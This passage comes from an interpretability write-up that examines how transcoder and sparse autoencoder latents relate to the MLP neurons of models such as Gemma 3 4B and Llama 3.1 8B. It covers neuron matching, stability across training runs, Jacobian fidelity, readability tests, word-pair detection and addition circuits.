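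Random starts also affect comparisons between SAE designs. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, each of the three starts gave a different winner, so a difference found by training each design once may be due to luck.

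### Matching a latent to a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder latents with the neurons of the MLP layer that the transcoder imitates.

They matched latents to the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The positive side responds most to the sum of the neuron's two sets of input weights, $w_{gate} + w_{up}$, and adds $w_{out}$ to the layer's output. The negative side responds most to $w_{gate} - w_{up}$ and adds $-w_{out}$. A latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ matches one side of a neuron if

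$$\cos(e,\; w_{gate} \pm w_{up}) > 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d,\; \pm w_{out}) > 0.7$$

with the same sign in both conditions. Some of the analyses use 0.6 instead. Both conditions matter, because a latent could respond to the same inputs as a neuron and write something else. Matches don't arise by chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The latent and neuron in a matched pair also tend to be active on the same tokens, although the latent is active on fewer. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matched latent was active about a third as often as its neuron.

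### Few latents, many activations

The researchers tested 13 public transcoders. In the second half of each model, matched latents made up between 3.6% and 31.1% of the dictionary, which is the transcoder's full list of latents. But in seven of the 13, they accounted for more than half of all activations. The table shows six examples, with averages over each half of the model:

| Model | Matched latents in the dictionary, later half | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
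|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Matches make up a small share of the dictionary largely because there are few neurons to match. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 sides, while the transcoder has 262,144 latents. If each side matched one latent, matches would make up 7.8% of the dictionary, close to the 7.2% in the table.

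Latents that match neurons make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because they are active far more often. Suppose 7 of a dictionary's 100 latents match neurons. If each of the 7 is active on 15 tokens and each of the other 93 on one, the matched latents produce 105 of the 198 activations, or 53%.

This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues, who found no neuron counterpart for 66% of a transcoder's latents. They counted each latent once, however rarely it was active. Most latents in a dictionary can be unlike any neuron even if most of those active on a typical token are copies of neurons. Ye and colleagues also studied a middle layer and compared only output directions.

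The activation count is the better guide for explaining an ordinary prediction. Matched latents also made up about 40% or more of the late-layer units in circuits for nearly every transcoder tested. But someone looking for a concept nobody has named may care most about a latent that is active once in a million tokens, and such a latent hardly affects the activation count.

### Repeat training, small changes and starting points

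Shabalin and Piotrowski next asked whether the unmatched latents describe the layer too. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start. A latent counted as stable if the other run had one with similar encoder and decoder directions:

| Latents in the transcoder | Stable | Matched to a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
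| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest transcoder, 78% of the stable latents matched neurons. A transcoder about 30 times wider had only slightly more than twice as many stable latents. If each run sampled at random from a huge stock of equally useful features, the number should have grown about a thousandfold.

JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with about 262,000 latents had 67,000 stable latents but only 13,000 that matched neurons, so at least four fifths of the stable ones had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this group. It is a serious exception to their claim that the reliable latents are mostly copies of neurons, especially as many of the public transcoders they tested are JumpReLU models.

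Another test checks whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input the way the layer does. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. A transcoder can predict the layer's output correctly and still have the wrong Jacobian. Suppose a layer computes $2x_1$, and $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the training data. A transcoder that computes $2x_2$ makes no errors on those data, but its Jacobian is (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), so it would mispredict the effect of changing $x_1$ alone.

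In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of a public transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the real layer. Using only the matched latents gave about the same figure, while using only the unmatched ones gave about 0.05. So although the unmatched latents helped to predict the layer's output, they captured little of how it responds to small changes. However, this average gives little weight to rare latents, and even the whole transcoder's score was low. A similar number of the layer's most active neurons generally scored higher, which is less surprising because the real Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons.

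The researchers also compared trained latents with their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of the matched latents typically ended up unrelated to their starting directions. The other latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, which helps explain why a different start produces different latents. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents moved far from their starting directions whether or not they matched a neuron, so the difference between matched and other latents also depends on the training method.

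Starting the encoder from neuron directions raised the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Two very different sets of latents can therefore fit a layer about equally well, which weakens the case for treating any one set as the model's true features. The result also shows that a high count of matches between latents and neurons can come from the starting point.

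### Readability at high and low activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the readability of neurons and transcoder latents with a sorting test. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one new passage, and had to decide which unit the new passage activates. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range.

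The choice of passages is therefore a likely reason neurons did much better in Ye and colleagues' test than in Paulo and colleagues'. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is weakly active.

Transcoders can separate some of these meanings. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons in one layer that each also respond to other things. The transcoder had latents specifically for red, each combining two to four neurons. This single case is consistent with the transcoder resolving superposition.

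### Word pairs

Transcoders had their clearest advantage in detecting pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 pairs from web text and searched the first six layers for the single unit that best separated each pair from passages containing only one of its words. The passage that most activated the chosen unit contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons had a high average AUC of 0.988 in the main summary.

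This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a neuron in an early layer can separate one pair from similar ones and still respond more strongly to something else. Neuron 2946 in GPT-2 Small differs because it responds to many familiar pairs without identifying any one of them.

The 75.6% comes from Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7% and an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6%, although their AUCs were similar. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more of them because it divides its MLP layers into separate "experts" and uses only a few for each token. The neurons in these experts reached 20.1%.

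### Line position and addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked two mechanisms that researchers had already studied in other ways. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had found units that respond at particular distances from the start of a line, which helps the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to different widths. They picked the eight clearest in layer 20, and seven of these each followed the activity of a single neuron. Under a looser definition, 142 latents across the model peaked at some position, but only 27 had encoders closely aligned with a neuron.

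The second mechanism is addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced it to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the residual stream, and 63 of them are closely aligned with these neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the neurons and the latents seem to correspond to the same mechanism.

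Accuracy was 75.2% after removing only the 63 aligned latents, but 30.6% after removing all 87. The other 24 must therefore matter once the aligned ones are gone, perhaps because they carry some of the same information. The researchers regard these 24 as artefacts because removing them alone had no noticeable effect, but that test would miss an effect that appears only when the aligned latents are also removed.

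### Which latents the matching covers

The main results concern transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. The matches are weaker in early layers, where Gemma 3 4B's matched latents accounted for only 22% of activations. GPT-2 Small, which has a different kind of neuron, wasn't tested.

There is less evidence on SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B. With a looser cut-off of 0.5, 4.4% of latents matched neurons, and these accounted for 19.2% of activations. Of the matched latents, 83.4% reappeared in the second run, compared with 1.2% of the other latents.

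They didn't test SAEs on the residual stream, where Ferrando and colleagues found the known-entity and unknown-entity latents. A real feature there needn't resemble any single neuron, but repeat training and a random transformer would still be useful checks on those two latents. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of Gemma could separate known from unknown names only by their wording, so comparing its best score with the original would show how much of the separation depends on what the model has learned.
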